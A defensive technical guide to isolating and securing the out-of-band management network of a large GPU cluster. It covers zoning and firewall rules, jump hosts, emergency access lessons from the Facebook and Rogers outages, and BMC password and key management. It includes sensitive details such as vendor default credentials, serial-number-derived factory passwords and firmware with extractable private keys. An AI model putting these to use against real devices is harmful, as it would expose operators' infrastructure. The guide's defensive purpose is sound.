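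The following plan uses the device counts in NVIDIA's parts list for the 127-server B200 SuperPOD. It keeps the eight out-of-band switches and connects them to two new switches, which connect to a pair of firewalls. The firewalls are the gateway for every zone, so traffic between zones has to cross them. Cisco's *NextGen Out-of-Band Data Center Management Network with EVPN VXLAN* also divides a dedicated management network, but uses VXLAN to do it.

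NVIDIA's list has five general management servers and four appliances that run its InfiniBand management software, UFM. The plan assumes that two of the five servers are head nodes. The other three run services for users, so only their BMCs connect to the management network. The plan adds two jump hosts, a log and time server, and a monitoring server.

| Zone | Devices | Address range | Room for |
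|---|---|---|---|
| Server BMCs | 127 | 10.20.0.0/24 | 251 |
| Switches | 82 (64 InfiniBand, 8 in-band, 10 management) | 10.20.1.0/25 | 123 |
| Power | 108 PDUs | 10.20.1.128/25 | 123 |
| DPU BMCs | Up to 254 | 10.20.2.0/23 | 507 |
| Management servers | 10 | 10.20.4.0/26 | 59 |
| Management servers' BMCs | 13 | 10.20.4.64/27 | 27 |
| Storage controllers | Varies | 10.20.4.128/25 | 123 |

The number after the slash sets the size of each range. A /24 has 256 addresses, and each increase of one halves the size. The last column excludes the two addresses that every subnet reserves and the three used for the pair of firewalls and their shared gateway address. All seven ranges fit in one /21 block of 2,048 addresses, with room for growth.

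NVIDIA's sample address plan for smaller SuperPODs has only 30 usable addresses in its power subnet, too few for 108 PDUs. Operators should count their devices before copying a sample plan.

The management servers' BMCs need their own zone because they are the most valuable targets. Someone who takes over a head node's BMC can take over the head node, and from there control every server in the cluster. If that BMC shared a zone with the GPU servers' BMCs, one mistake in port isolation would let an intruder attack it from any of them.

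The PDUs and switches are in separate zones for a similar reason. An intruder who gets into one PDU shouldn't be able to attack the switches, and one who controls a switch shouldn't be able to cut the power. NVIDIA's GB300 plan is less strict and puts power equipment in the same group of subnets as some of the switches.

NVIDIA's parts list has one management cable per server, so it doesn't include the DPU BMCs. The B300 design connects two of these BMCs per server, which would take 254 more ports here. Together with the firewalls, they would need slightly more addresses than a /24 provides, so the plan reserves a /23. Connecting the BMCs would also require at least five more switches, because the plan already uses 340 of the 384 ports on its eight switches and leaves the other 44 for storage.

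### Allowed flows

The next table lists every connection the firewalls allow. The source is the device that starts the connection, and "inbound" and "outbound" are relative to the managed devices.

| Source | Destination | Port | Direction | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head nodes | All BMC zones | TCP 443 | Inbound | Redfish: power, sensors, firmware |
| Head nodes | Server BMCs | UDP 623 | Inbound | IPMI, only if the cluster software needs it |
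| Head nodes | Ethernet switches | TCP 22 | Inbound | Switch configuration |
| UFM servers | InfiniBand switches | TCP 22, 443 | Inbound | InfiniBand management |
| Jump hosts | All device zones | TCP 22, 443 | Inbound | Administrators' logins |
| Monitoring server | Switches, PDUs, storage | UDP 161 | Inbound | Read-only SNMPv3 |
| All device zones | Log and time server | TCP 6514 | Outbound | Encrypted logs |
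| All device zones | Log and time server | UDP 123 | Outbound | Clock |
| Administrators' VPN | Jump hosts | TCP 22 | Into the management network | Staff access |
| Log and time server | Company time server | UDP 123 | Out of the management network | Clock |
| Any other source | Any other destination, including the internet | All | All | Denied |

The devices need a few adjustments to work with so few rules. Static addresses remove the need for DHCP, and if the log and time server also has a fixed address, the devices don't need name lookups. Some BMCs use extra ports for the remote screen or virtual media, and an operator can allow only the jump hosts to reach them. Older devices that can't encrypt their logs will need an exception too.

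Under these rules, the two head nodes and two jump hosts can each connect to all 127 server BMCs, for a total of 508 paths. A BMC can start a connection to only one machine, the log and time server. That server becomes an obvious target, so it shouldn't store passwords for other devices or be able to log in to them. A compromised BMC could also send malicious replies to a head node that connects to it, so the head nodes' software needs prompt updates.

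The rules need a stateful firewall, which tracks which side started each connection and allows only the matching replies. Many switch access lists check each packet separately, so they need a second rule for replies. For example, HPE's *Node Management Network (NMN) Isolation*, which covers the network connecting the operating systems in HPE's Cray supercomputers, combines private VLANs with an access list that denies all traffic it doesn't explicitly allow. One rule lets management nodes open SSH connections to compute nodes, and another lets replies return from port 22. As written, the second rule would also match a new connection that an intruder on a compute node started from port 22. Switch access lists are still a useful second layer, but they shouldn't be the only control on which side can start a connection.

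An operator who can't afford firewalls could use these switch rules and, if the switch supports it, allow replies only on connections that are already open. This usually works for TCP but not for UDP, which IPMI and SNMP use. Access lists must also cover IPv6, or devices could use it to bypass rules written only for IPv4.

Blocking internet access makes it much harder for an intruder to control hidden software on a BMC from outside or to send stolen data out directly. It also stops devices from connecting to their manufacturers' cloud services. Staff can download updates elsewhere, check them and copy them to a head node, which sends them to the BMCs. In NVIDIA's Rubin design, the default route (the path for traffic to unknown destinations) uses only the main uplink. The management uplink should likewise have no default route, so that a mistaken firewall rule doesn't immediately open a path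 to the internet.

An operator with several data centres should build a separate management network in each. Chamorro and Weekly write in *Cloudflare’s approach to handling BMC vulnerabilities* that Cloudflare's out-of-band networks are accessible only within their own data centres. With this design, each site can use the same rules, and an intruder who gets into one doesn't automatically have a path to the BMCs in the rest.

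The firewalls should log every connection they deny. Where possible, the switches should also count the packets that port isolation or access lists block. HPE's access list has a counter on almost every rule, including the final one that denies everything else. BMCs have few reasons to start connections, so when one tries to reach another BMC, a PDU or the internet, the cause is almost always a wrong setting or an intruder.

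## How should administrators and software reach the management network, including during an outage?

Administrators should reach the management network only through a jump host, and software should reach it only from a few servers that ordinary users can't log in to. The firewall rules for the 127-server cluster let these machines through, so an intruder who takes one over gets the same access. Operators also need a second way in that doesn't depend on the production network, because they need management access most when that network has failed. Large outages at Facebook in 2021 and at the Canadian telecom company Rogers Communications in 2022 took longer to fix because staff had lost remote access.

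### From a laptop to one BMC

Suppose a compute tray hangs at night and an administrator has to restart it from home:

1. The administrator uses a laptop that the company manages, with current updates and security software. The gateway in the next step refuses other computers.
2. The laptop connects to a VPN gateway, which creates an encrypted tunnel into a private network, or to an access proxy, which checks each request and passes on only those for a particular service.
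3. The administrator logs in with a password and a second factor, such as a physical security key.
4. The gateway lets the laptop reach the jump host and nothing else on the management network. The administrator logs in there with a personal account.
5. The administrator asks for access to that tray's BMC and gives a reason. An access system grants it for one hour.
6. The jump host opens its own connection to the BMC, and the administrator restarts the tray. The jump host records the session and sends the record to the log server as the work goes on.
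7. After an hour, the access system ends the session and withdraws the permission.

The second factor stops someone who has only a stolen password, but malware on the administrator's laptop can still use a session the administrator has already opened. The laptop therefore needs to be secured as carefully as the login.

For the VPN, Cisco recommends a dedicated firewall for engineering and operations staff, with a separate range of addresses for each group. The firewall can then admit cluster administrators to the jump hosts and refuse everyone else. Cisco also advises blocking connections between VPN users, so that one infected laptop can't attack another, and checking monthly for unused accounts.

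Cisco's advice to tie VPN logins to the company's central directory is more debatable. Doing so makes it easy to revoke access when people leave, but the NSA warns against sharing login services between the management and production networks. An operator can get most of the convenience and isolation by using the central directory for the VPN and separate accounts, with their own security keys, for the jump host. An intruder who controls the central directory could then reach the jump host's login prompt but couldn't log in.

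A jump host protects the BMCs only if the administrator's connection ends there. SSH, the usual protocol for remote logins, has a forwarding feature that can pass traffic through to another machine. With forwarding on, malware on an administrator's laptop could attack the BMC directly, and the jump host could record only that a connection took place, because the contents are encrypted. Operators should turn forwarding off. Administrators who need a BMC's web page can run a browser on the jump host and view it from the laptop through a remote desktop. If the remote desktop runs over SSH, operators can allow forwarding to the remote-desktop service alone.

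The NSA recommends at least two dedicated management hosts, so that a failure or an update doesn't lock everyone out. These hosts need prompt patches and should not have email or general web access.

According to Cisco, a jump host can record sessions, commands and file transfers. The BMCs' own logs are a useful check on these records. Chamorro and Weekly report that Cloudflare's BMCs log successful and failed logins, the interface each person used, power changes and firmware updates. If a BMC records an administrator's login and no jump host has a matching session, someone has reached the BMC without going through a jump host.

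The one-hour limit means an intruder who hijacks the administrator's session can reach one BMC instead of 127. It doesn't help if the intruder takes over the jump host itself, because the firewall rules in the earlier plan always let jump hosts connect to every device. An access system that also opens and closes the firewall rule for each session would fix this. But a fault in that system could then block all access, so the emergency path shouldn't depend on it.

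### What US federal agencies must do

CISA's *BOD 23-02*, a binding operational directive issued on 13 June 2023, is the one US government rule specifically about exposed management interfaces. It applies to federal civilian agencies' systems, including those that outside companies host, so a GPU provider with a federal customer may have to meet it for that customer's systems. It doesn't cover national security systems or certain military and intelligence systems.

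The directive covers routers, switches, firewalls, VPN gateways, proxies, load balancers and server management interfaces such as iLO and iDRAC, but it does not list PDUs. It also covers serial ports if a console server makes them available over the network.

When CISA notifies an agency of an interface on the public internet, or the agency finds one itself, the agency has 14 days to do at least one of two things:

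- take the interface off the internet, so that people can reach it only from an internal network;
- put a separate access control in front of it, as part of a "zero trust" design, which checks every request wherever it comes from.

CISA prefers the separate access control. Under the implementation guidance for CISA's *BOD 23-02*, the control must be separate from the device so that it still works if the management interface has a flaw. A login page on the BMC wouldn't count. An agency that can't finish in 14 days must send CISA a remediation plan within that time.

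For the directive's first requirement, CISA recommends an isolated management network but accepts any internal one. Its guidance includes an acceptable layout in which the management interfaces are accessible from inside the enterprise network, so an agency could comply while every office computer could still connect to its BMCs. Since attackers can exploit many internal BMCs without a login, a GPU operator should treat the directive as a minimum.

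CISA promised to review the directive within two years, but no revised version seems to have followed. Later directives deal with other problems. For example, BOD 26-02, issued in February 2026, gives agencies deadlines spread over 24 months to replace network-edge devices whose manufacturers no longer supply security updates. According to GovCIO's *CISA Tells Agencies to Remove These Vulnerable Edge Devices*, agencies had to report these devices by 5 May. An old VPN gateway in front of a management network could fall under that rule.

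The 14-day rule in BOD 23-02 appears to be still in force. On 10 June 2026, CISA (2026) issued BOD 26-04, which changes how quickly agencies must install security updates and replaces BOD 19-02 and BOD 22-01, but not BOD 23-02. The ten directives CISA closed early in 2026 were emergency directives, a separate series, as Greig reported in *CISA sunsets 10 emergency directives*. ExecutiveGov lists public exposure as one of four criteria that set the urgency of a fix under BOD 26-04, so an agency with a vulnerable BMC on the internet may have to patch it quickly as well as remove it from the internet.

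### Which servers connect to both networks

Software can't use the same path as a person, because a head node may have to restart hundreds of trays without anyone present. NVIDIA's *Management Servers*, part of the 2026 design for clusters of DGX Rubin NVL8 servers, specifies ten servers to run the cluster:

| Servers | Number | Networks the operating system joins |
|---|---|---|
| Head nodes, running NVIDIA's Base Command Manager | 2 | In-band and out-of-band |
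| Kubernetes servers for administrators' services | 3 | In-band and out-of-band |
| Kubernetes servers for users' services, such as Run:ai | 3 | In-band and storage |
| Slurm login nodes | 2 | In-band and storage |

Kubernetes is software that runs services in containers across several servers. Slurm and Run:ai both schedule users' jobs on the GPUs.

Five of the ten servers connect to both the in-band and out-of-band networks. Users work on the other five, so an intruder with a researcher's stolen password would probably arrive there first. From a login node, the intruder would have to break into a head node or one of the administrators' servers before attacking the BMCs over the network. Connecting a login node to the out-of-band network with a second cable for convenience, or letting users log in to a head node, would remove this protection.

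All ten servers also have a BMC on the out-of-band network, so even the login nodes have a management cable. An operator checking the cabling should confirm that this cable goes to the BMC's port and not to a port the operating system uses.

In NVIDIA's settings for GB200 and GB300 clusters, the head nodes send commands over the management network and also assign addresses on it through DHCP. The example reserves 105 addresses for devices that don't have one yet. This helps during installation, but an unknown device may get an address as soon as someone plugs it in. It also exposes a service on the head node that any compromised BMC could attack. Once the devices have fixed addresses, the operator should test whether the cluster works with DHCP turned off on the management network.

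### How to limit what a head node can pass on

A server with a port on each network can route traffic between them. Linux does this only if packet forwarding is on, so operators should turn it off on head nodes for both IPv4 and IPv6. On small clusters, forwarding may be on because the compute nodes sometimes reach the internet through the head node. It is safer to send that traffic through a router or firewall instead.

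Kubernetes normally needs forwarding to move packets between containers and the network, so turning forwarding off on the three administrators' servers would probably break those servers. They need firewall rules instead that drop any packet travelling between the in-band and management ports. The rules must also cover containers, or a compromised dashboard could open connections to the BMCs.

Even with forwarding disabled, Linux usually accepts packets for any of its own addresses on any network interface. A program that listens only on the head node's management address may therefore be reachable from the production side. The head node's firewall should check which interface a packet arrived on as well as its destination address.

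None of this stops an intruder who has logged in to the head node, who can use that node's management port directly. The damage depends on what the BMC accounts the head node uses are allowed to do. Redfish has three standard roles: ReadOnly, Operator and Administrator. A monitoring program needs only ReadOnly, and a program that restarts servers can usually work as Operator. Firmware updates need more privileges, so they should use a separate account that is active only during maintenance. Roles limit the damage only if the BMC enforces them, and the OpenBMC flaw in IBM's bulletin let read-only users make themselves administrators.

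A Redfish proxy adds a check outside the BMC. Each Redfish request names a resource, such as a server's power control, and says whether to read it, change it or start an action on it. The proxy compares the request with a list and passes on only what the list permits. It might use these rules:

| Request | Monitoring | Head node | Maintenance tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read temperatures, power draw and faults | Yes | Yes | Yes |
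| Restart a server or turn it off | No | Yes, with a limit | Yes |
| Make a server start from the network next time | No | Yes | Yes |
| Attach virtual boot media | No | No | Yes |
| Install firmware | No | No | Yes |
| Change accounts or BMC network settings | No | No | No |

Administrators would make changes in the last row through a jump host.

The limit on restarts prevents an intruder from turning off the whole cluster at once. A cluster of 64 GB200 racks has 1,152 compute trays. At 18 restarts a minute, or one rack's worth, restarting them all would take 64 minutes, long enough for staff to notice and intervene. The operator would need an exception for emergencies such as a cooling failure.

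The proxy has to decrypt each request to check it, so it needs its own trusted certificate and its own login to the BMCs. The firewall must also block the head node from connecting to the BMCs directly. IPMI can't pass through a Redfish proxy, and some cluster software may need to connect directly to each BMC, so an operator should test whether its software works through a proxy before buying or building one.

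A well-designed proxy can protect the BMCs' firmware and accounts from a compromised head node, but not the servers' operating systems, because the head node installs them. After an intrusion, staff could then rebuild the head node and reinstall the servers, with much less reason to suspect hidden code in thousands of BMCs.

Sensor data needs its own route because many people want temperature and power readings, but few of them should be able to connect to a BMC. A collector inside the management network can read the sensors and send the results to a dashboard on the production side. This requires one extra firewall rule, which allows the collector to open a connection to the dashboard but allows no connections in the other direction.

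The dashboard could still send malicious replies to the collector over that connection. A data diode prevents this because its hardware can carry signals in only one direction. It costs more, and the sender can't confirm that data arrived, so most operators can reasonably use the firewall rule and keep the collector's software up to date. The collector's accounts should be read-only.

### Side entrances

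Manufacturers' support services can create a path around all these controls. Some equipment opens a permanent connection to the manufacturer, which support engineers can use to log in from outside. The cluster's security then depends on the manufacturer's. Cisco describes a better arrangement, which gives outside engineers temporary access through a jump host. A staff member should open each session and watch it. If the manufacturer needs only fault logs, staff can export and send them.

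Cellular modems are useful in an outage, as the Rogers case shows, but a technician can also add one without telling the security team. Some console servers have one built in. The modem's traffic goes out over the phone network and bypasses the company's firewall. Depending on the contract, the modem may have a public address that anyone on the internet can try to connect to.

That address belongs to the carrier, so a scan of the operator's address ranges will miss it. Checking phone bills for SIM cards is a better way to find forgotten modems. The operator should ask the carrier for private addresses for the modems it keeps, and make each one connect through a firewall.

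IP KVMs are another common shortcut. A technician who finds the jump host slow can plug one into a head node and control the server from anywhere. The cheapest model that runZero's *Out-of-Band, Part 1* reviewed in June 2025 costs $25 and offers as much control as a BMC, with none of the logging described above. Some models also imitate small mouse movements to keep the screen from locking, so an intruder who takes over the KVM may find an administrator's session still open.

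runZero found about 1,000 of these devices on the public internet, across six product lines, and their security varied greatly. The free version of TinyPilot had no login at all, and one in its default state had exposed a US Defense Department workstation. NanoKVM received the lowest grade, partly because of a bug in which changing the web password left the old SSH password working. PiKVM did well, with an A-minus.

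GL.iNet's Comet, which uses PiKVM's code, got the same grade, although runZero noted that the Comet's cloud service and other additions gave attackers more places to attack. Good code on the device does little to protect it if an attacker can control the device through the manufacturer's servers.

Almost every server in a GPU cluster has a BMC, so an operator can ban IP KVMs. runZero suggests enforcing the ban by looking for the devices' hardware addresses on the network, their connections to known cloud services, and the USB and monitor names they present to the host. A careful intruder can change those names, so staff should also check for IP KVMs behind the head nodes and jump hosts when they visit the racks.

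### How Facebook lost its way in

On 4 October 2021, during routine maintenance, a Facebook engineer issued a command to measure spare capacity on the backbone, the network that joins the company's data centres. According to Facebook (2021), the command instead took down every backbone connection, and the tool that should have blocked it failed to do so because of a bug.

Facebook's DNS servers, which turn names such as facebook.com into addresses, were designed to withdraw from the internet when they couldn't reach a data centre, and all of them did. The servers still worked, but nobody could find them. Many of the internal tools that engineers would have used to investigate also stopped working.

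Facebook's out-of-band network was also down during the October 2021 outage. Facebook doesn't explain why, so we can't tell from the outage which design mistake to avoid. The company had to send engineers to its data centres, where strict physical security slowed them down and the routers were hard to modify even with physical access. Snopes' *What Caused the October 2021 Facebook Outage?* (2021) adds that employees were locked out of offices because their badges had stopped working, which Facebook's own account doesn't mention.

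Power was also a problem because individual data centres were using tens of megawatts less than usual, and bringing everything back at once could have damaged electrical systems. Facebook restored its services gradually, drawing on drills in which it had shut down whole regions. A large GPU cluster carries a similar risk, so a script that turns on every tray at once is a poor recovery plan.

### How Rogers Communications lost its way in

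The Rogers Communications outage is better documented, because Canada's telecoms regulator, the CRTC, commissioned an independent review. Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024) traces the failure to staff removing a filter from some routers during an upgrade on 8 July 2022. The resulting flood of routing data crashed the core routers, which carried both mobile and fixed-line traffic. More than 12 million customers lost service.

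| Approximate time from the start | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 minutes | Core routers begin to fail |
| 47 minutes | The incident manager starts a conference call |
| 1 hour 17 minutes | The chief technology officer tells two rival carriers about the outage and warns them of possible cyberattacks |
| 2 hours 7 minutes | Staff reach the network operations centre |
| 5 hours | The company sends other carriers' SIM cards to remote sites |
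| 14 hours | Engineers identify the cause |
| 26 hours | The outage ends |

The company's management network ran over the same core that had failed. The operations centre had no backup link from another carrier. Most staff used the company's own phones and internet service, so they also had trouble reaching each other. Technicians had to travel to the routers.

Lack of management access explains only part of the delay. Staff had made several changes that night and at first tried to reverse the wrong one. They also lacked the routers' error logs, which they could probably have collected much sooner over a working management network. The warning about cyberattacks suggests that the company still couldn't rule out an attack more than an hour into the outage.

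Afterwards, Rogers built a management network with its own core and installed links from other carriers to its console servers. In a July 2026 filing summarised in the CRTC's *General Information*, Rogers confirmed that it had carried out all of Xona's recommendations.

GPU clusters can repeat the mistake on a smaller scale if BMC traffic crosses the same spine switches as in-band traffic. Cisco's rule is that management traffic should never cross the devices it controls. An engineer writing for the Internet Society cites both outages and points out that without management access, staff often can't even shut down a faulty device.

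### Hidden dependencies

A separate management network can still rely on something outside it. These are the dependencies most likely to cause trouble:

| Dependency | How it can block recovery | A more independent arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| DNS | Staff and tools can't find devices by name | A current list of addresses on the jump hosts and on paper |
| Login service | The VPN or jump host can't check passwords or second factors | Security keys that the emergency gateway can check by itself |
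| Power | The management switches and firewalls go down with the racks | Two power feeds and a battery |
| Carrier | The main and backup links fail together | Two companies with separate networks and cable routes |
| Door locks | Badge readers can't contact their server | Readers that work locally, and physical keys |
| Phones and chat | Staff can't coordinate | SIM cards from another carrier and a printed contact list |

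A planned backup can easily share a point of failure with the main link. A company might buy a fibre link and a cellular backup from the same carrier. Both would have failed in the Rogers Communications outage, because the carrier's mobile and fixed-line services shared a core network. Links from two carriers can also run through the same duct under the street, where one digger can cut both.

If a management switch draws power from a PDU that staff control through that same switch, turning off its outlet by mistake also cuts the connection they need to turn it back on. Management switches and firewalls should therefore use outlets that nobody can switch remotely. Cisco recommends two power supplies on separate feeds for each management router, switch and console server.

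Physical keys need the same thought. A network operator's advice, quoted in deleskie's *Re: Disaster Recovery Process* (2021), is not to lock them behind the access system they are meant to bypass. (deleskie's own suggestion was a fire axe.)

### An emergency path that isn't an open door

The emergency path should avoid all of these dependencies and still demand as much proof of identity as the normal one. For a single data centre, it could work like this:

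- A cellular, satellite or fibre link from a second carrier ends at a small firewall with its own VPN. No console server or BMC has an address on that link.
- The firewall checks each administrator's security key against its own stored list, so it works when the company directory is down.
- The VPN leads to a second jump host, which records sessions on its own disk and copies them to the log server when it can.
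- From there, administrators can reach only the console server, management switches and management firewalls. They use these to repair the normal path and then use that path for everything else.
- Each login sends a text message to several people.

Removing someone from the company directory won't remove them from the firewall's stored list of keys, so staff should update both on the day someone leaves. Any emergency passwords also have to be available without the company network.

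Operators disagree about whether such a link should stay on. Turning it off removes a target for attackers, but somebody at the site then has to turn it on, and a dead modem or expired SIM may go unnoticed until an outage. If the link turns on automatically when the main one fails, an attacker who can cut the main link can also open the emergency one. For a site without staff at night, leaving the link on and monitoring it is usually better, provided that only the VPN service accepts connections. A site with staff always present can keep it unplugged and test it every month.

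Stronger checks will sometimes slow a repair. Requiring a second administrator to approve each emergency login, for example, might add ten minutes. After its outage, Facebook judged that better everyday security was worth a slower recovery from a rare failure. The case is at least as strong for a cluster that holds valuable model weights, because theft of the weights, unlike an outage, can't be undone.

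Automatic rollback can prevent some emergencies by returning a router or firewall to its previous configuration unless the administrator confirms a change within a few minutes. An administrator who accidentally blocks their own access only has to wait for the rollback to restore it. Rollback is well suited to the management network's own firewalls, where a single bad rule can lock out everyone. Rogers Communications had not set it up on the routers involved in its outage, although Xona couldn't tell whether it would have helped.

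Facebook and Rogers Communications had both run drills before their outages, but Facebook had never simulated the loss of its whole backbone, and Rogers's drills hadn't revealed the missing backup links or the shortage of SIM cards. A useful test for a GPU cluster is to cut off the production network, the company's DNS and its login service together, and then ask two people at home, neither of whom built the emergency path, to read a switch's console, repair the normal path and restart one tray.

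## How should passwords and keys be managed across thousands of devices?

Every management interface should have its own random password, which software changes automatically and keeps in a vault, a server that encrypts secrets and logs who reads them. Many operators use one password everywhere, partly because their management software is designed to use one. That is especially dangerous for BMCs, because an intruder who takes over one can often read its stored passwords and use them on all the others.

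### How a fleet ends up with one password

Some equipment still arrives with the same published password on every unit. NVIDIA's *BMC Credentials and Factory Reset* lists "admin" as both the default username and password for a GB200 compute tray. Staff usually use a script to change thousands of default passwords, and the simplest script sets the same new password on every device. The sample commands on NVIDIA's page include a password, so anyone who pastes them unchanged sets the BMC's password to one that is publicly available.

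Giving each unit a different factory password avoids a shared default but makes scripts harder to write. When Supermicro made this change, Boston's *Supermicro BMC/IPMI Password Policy* (2019) warned customers that they would need a record of every password. Boston, a reseller, offered to look up the passwords and supply them ready for use in scripts. Because the reseller can find these passwords, customers should replace them during installation.

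A password can also be unique without being secret. According to GIGABYTE's *BMC Unique Pre-Programmed Password Implementation Announcement*, its servers have used the last 11 characters of the motherboard's serial number as the pre-programmed BMC password since March 2020. Serial numbers often appear in inventories and support requests.

Cluster software often replaces these different factory passwords with a single one. NVIDIA Infra Controller (NICo), which manages servers in GPU data centres, logs in to each new BMC with its factory password and then sets a site-wide password. NVIDIA's *BMC and Out-of-Band Setup* lists one credential for all host BMCs and another for all DPU BMCs, but *Ingesting Hosts* gives one command that stores the password for both groups. If the two groups share a password, it opens 3,456 BMCs in a cluster of 64 GB200 racks.

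Some tools require shared passwords. Azure Operator Nexus, a Microsoft platform for telecom companies, blocks network upgrades unless all the device passwords match, according to Microsoft's *Secret rotation in Nexus Network Fabric*.

Staff can manage blade servers through a controller in the enclosure, so they may never log in to the individual BMCs or change the factory passwords.

### What an intruder can learn from one BMC

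IPMI requires BMCs to store passwords in a recoverable form, so a long random password gives no protection once an intruder can decrypt the stored copy. In 2013, Rapid7's *A Penetration Tester's Guide to IPMI and BMCs* warned about sharing passwords between BMCs. At the time, Supermicro's BMCs stored them as plain text.

Manufacturers now encrypt the passwords, but OpenBMC stores the key with them and Supermicro builds the same key into every unit's firmware. Lenovo's security chip should protect the passwords if someone copies only the BMC's flash memory. It probably doesn't stop an intruder who can run code on the BMC, because the BMC has to decrypt the passwords itself. With any of these designs, if each device has its own password, a stolen one exposes only that device rather than the whole fleet.

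Supermicro's fleet-wide key also makes backups dangerous. Moore opened a configuration backup from an older model, the X10, using only keys from its firmware image. The backup included the BMC's password store. Operators should therefore protect these backups as carefully as a list of passwords and keep them off office file servers.

### runZero's password counts

runZero found 3,065 devices in its scans that still used a manufacturer's published default password. Moore lists 1,442 from Dell, 1,138 with AMI or ASRock firmware, 241 from Supermicro, 241 from Lenovo or IBM, and 3 from Huawei. These counts are minimums, because runZero included only devices on which it had observed the exact password.

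Passwords that organisations had set themselves recurred in 1,083 records. This is direct evidence of reuse, although Moore doesn't say how many organisations or different passwords were involved.

HPE gives every iLO controller its own factory password, but runZero found 694 controllers, at 84 organisations, that apparently still used theirs:

| Controller | Controllers with a captured Administrator code | Still on the factory password | Share |
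|---|---|---|---|
| iLO 4 | 7,816 | 669 | 8.56% |
| iLO 5 | 4,185 | 1 | 0.02% |
| iLO 6 | 2,342 | 0 | 0% |
| Older or unidentified | 236 | 24 | 10.2% |

runZero identified these passwords by their format of eight digits. That format made up 17.2 percent of the iLO passwords it recovered, but only 0.22 percent of those from other brands. Of the 686 different values, 679 appeared on just one controller, as factory passwords should. The other seven account for the remaining 15 controllers. Random eight-digit numbers would almost never repeat in a sample this small, so a few of the 694 may be duplicate records or passwords that staff chose.

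runZero may have found factory passwords on a smaller share of iLO 5 controllers than iLO 4 controllers because of how it searched, rather than because owners became more careful. It searched only the eight-digit format, and HPE has also used passwords that mix letters and digits. If iLO 5 controllers mostly have the mixed format, the search would have missed nearly all of their factory passwords. At the iLO 4 rate, about 358 of the iLO 5 controllers would still be using them. One eight-GPU server could check this by searching the mixed format for all 4,185 controllers in about a day.

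Of the 694 controllers, 490 were in blade servers, which supports the explanation that staff had managed them through the enclosure. The last firmware that HPE released for iLO 4 was running on 269 of the controllers, probably including some of the blades, so current firmware is poor evidence that anyone has changed the password. Only six of the controllers were on the public internet, so an internet scan would have missed almost all of them.

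### Shared keys in firmware

Devices can also share cryptographic keys. When a head node connects to a BMC over HTTPS, the BMC uses a private key to prove its identity. If a manufacturer puts the same private key in every copy of its firmware, anyone can extract it. An intruder who intercepts the connection could then impersonate the BMC and collect the password the head node sends.

Moore counted 13,669 devices whose private key was in published firmware, 24,604 with the manufacturer's default certificate, and 114 with a shared SSH host key. The groups may overlap. He doesn't say how many devices runZero tested for each problem, so we can't calculate rates from these figures.

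A leaked key can also undermine certificate logins. Some of AMI's public firmware contains the private key of the certificate authority for Redfish client certificates. Anyone with that key can create certificates that will be accepted by any BMC that still trusts AMI's authority. Operators should replace the authority with their own before they turn on certificate logins.

Changing a password doesn't necessarily change these keys, as was the case with Huawei's default SNMP key. A setup script should replace the TLS certificate, SSH host key and SNMP credentials as separate steps, then check that the old ones no longer work.

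### Changing a password without losing access

A random password of 20 letters and digits is long enough and fits within IPMI's limit. NVIDIA's *Default Passwords and Policies* allows 12 to 20 characters for BlueField cards, so the length works there too. But the cards reject passwords with more than four pairs of neighbouring characters, such as "ab" or "67". About one random password in 4,500 breaks this rule, so with 2,304 cards there is roughly a 40 percent chance of at least one rejection. The software should check each password against the device's rules before setting it.

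A safe rotation has these steps:

1. The software generates a new password and saves it in the vault as pending. If it changed the device first and then crashed, nobody would know the new password.
2. It logs in with the current password and sets the new one.
3. It opens a fresh session with the new password, using each protocol that the cluster needs.
4. It confirms that the old password no longer works, then marks the new one as current.
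5. If the new password fails, it tries the old one once and reports the device to staff. Repeated attempts could lock the account. BlueField cards lock an account for 10 minutes after 10 failures in a row.

The software should start with a few devices of each model and stop if several fail. The vault should keep earlier versions of each password, because a device restored from a backup may return to an old one.

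Checking that the old password no longer works also catches rotations that changed nothing. NVIDIA's *Site Password Rotation* describes a tool that changes switch passwords across a site. Staff first save the new password, then update a setting so the tool uses it. If they forget the second step, the tool changes no passwords but still reports success for every switch.

In NVIDIA's *Device Password Rotation*, the tool compares each switch's planned configuration with its current one and proceeds without human approval only if nothing but the password differs. This prevents an unrelated mistake in a template from reaching every switch during a routine password change.

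Automatic rotation can miss some machines. Microsoft's Operator Nexus pauses rotation for a server that is unhealthy or that an operator has taken out of use. If someone changes a BMC's password by hand, the next rotation will probably fail because the software no longer has the right password. According to NVIDIA, NICo can rotate BMC passwords while a machine is unallocated, so a server on a long rental could keep the same password for months. Operators should track the age of every password and investigate any that are overdue for rotation.

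Shared passwords make rotation harder too. NVIDIA warns against starting a BMC rotation while its DPU provisioning software, DPF, manages any cards. DPF holds one password for all of them, so it can't log in to every card while some have the old password and others the new one. NVIDIA is tracking a change that would give DPF a separate credential for each device.

NVIDIA's *Create Or Update BMC Credential* shows that NICo's interface can already store a separate password for each BMC. The interface also has a setting that skips the usual password replacement on a chosen host. An operator may be able to keep unique passwords by combining these features, but should test the combination with restarts, firmware updates and DPU management before relying on it.

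Random passwords don't become easier to guess with age, so changing one matters most after someone has seen it or a device may have leaked it. Changing passwords on a regular schedule, perhaps every three months, still helps because it limits how long an attacker can use a leaked password if nobody detects the leak, and it shows which devices have dropped out of the system.

### A vault or one master secret?

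An operator can avoid storing thousands of passwords by calculating each one from a master secret:

`password = first 20 characters of encode(HMAC(M, device ID | version))`

M is a long random master secret, and "encode" turns the HMAC's output into letters and digits. The device ID could be a serial number. Increasing a device's version number changes only that device's password.

| | Vault | Master secret |
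|---|---|---|
| What the operator must protect | A database of passwords and its key | One secret |
| If an intruder gets it | Exposes the stored passwords | Exposes past, present and future passwords |
| Recovery after a theft | Rotate the passwords | Choose a new master secret and rotate the passwords |
| Record of who read which password | Yes | Only if a central service does the calculation |
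| During an outage | Needs a working vault or an offline copy | Needs the secret, device IDs and version numbers |

An intruder who reads one calculated password from a BMC can't recover the master secret if it is random. If it is a memorable phrase, they may be able to guess it by trying candidates until one produces the stolen password. GIGABYTE's factory passwords are weaker still, because they come from the serial number without any secret.

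The main advantage of a master secret is that staff can recover any password without a password database, though in practice they still need an accurate record of version numbers and of devices with unusual password rules. A vault is better for a large cluster because it can release one password for one job and record who asked for it. A small site without staff to run a vault could reasonably keep a master secret in a hardware security module, a device that calculates passwords without revealing the secret.

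Some password stores can't rotate passwords. SambaNova's *Device credentials* describes a manager for the company's AI racks that encrypts device passwords but doesn't change them, so the operator needs another tool for rotation.

### Separate accounts for software and people

If the head node, monitoring system and administrators all use one account, an operator can't block one without interrupting the others, and the BMC's log can't show which of them made a change. Each BMC should have separate accounts:

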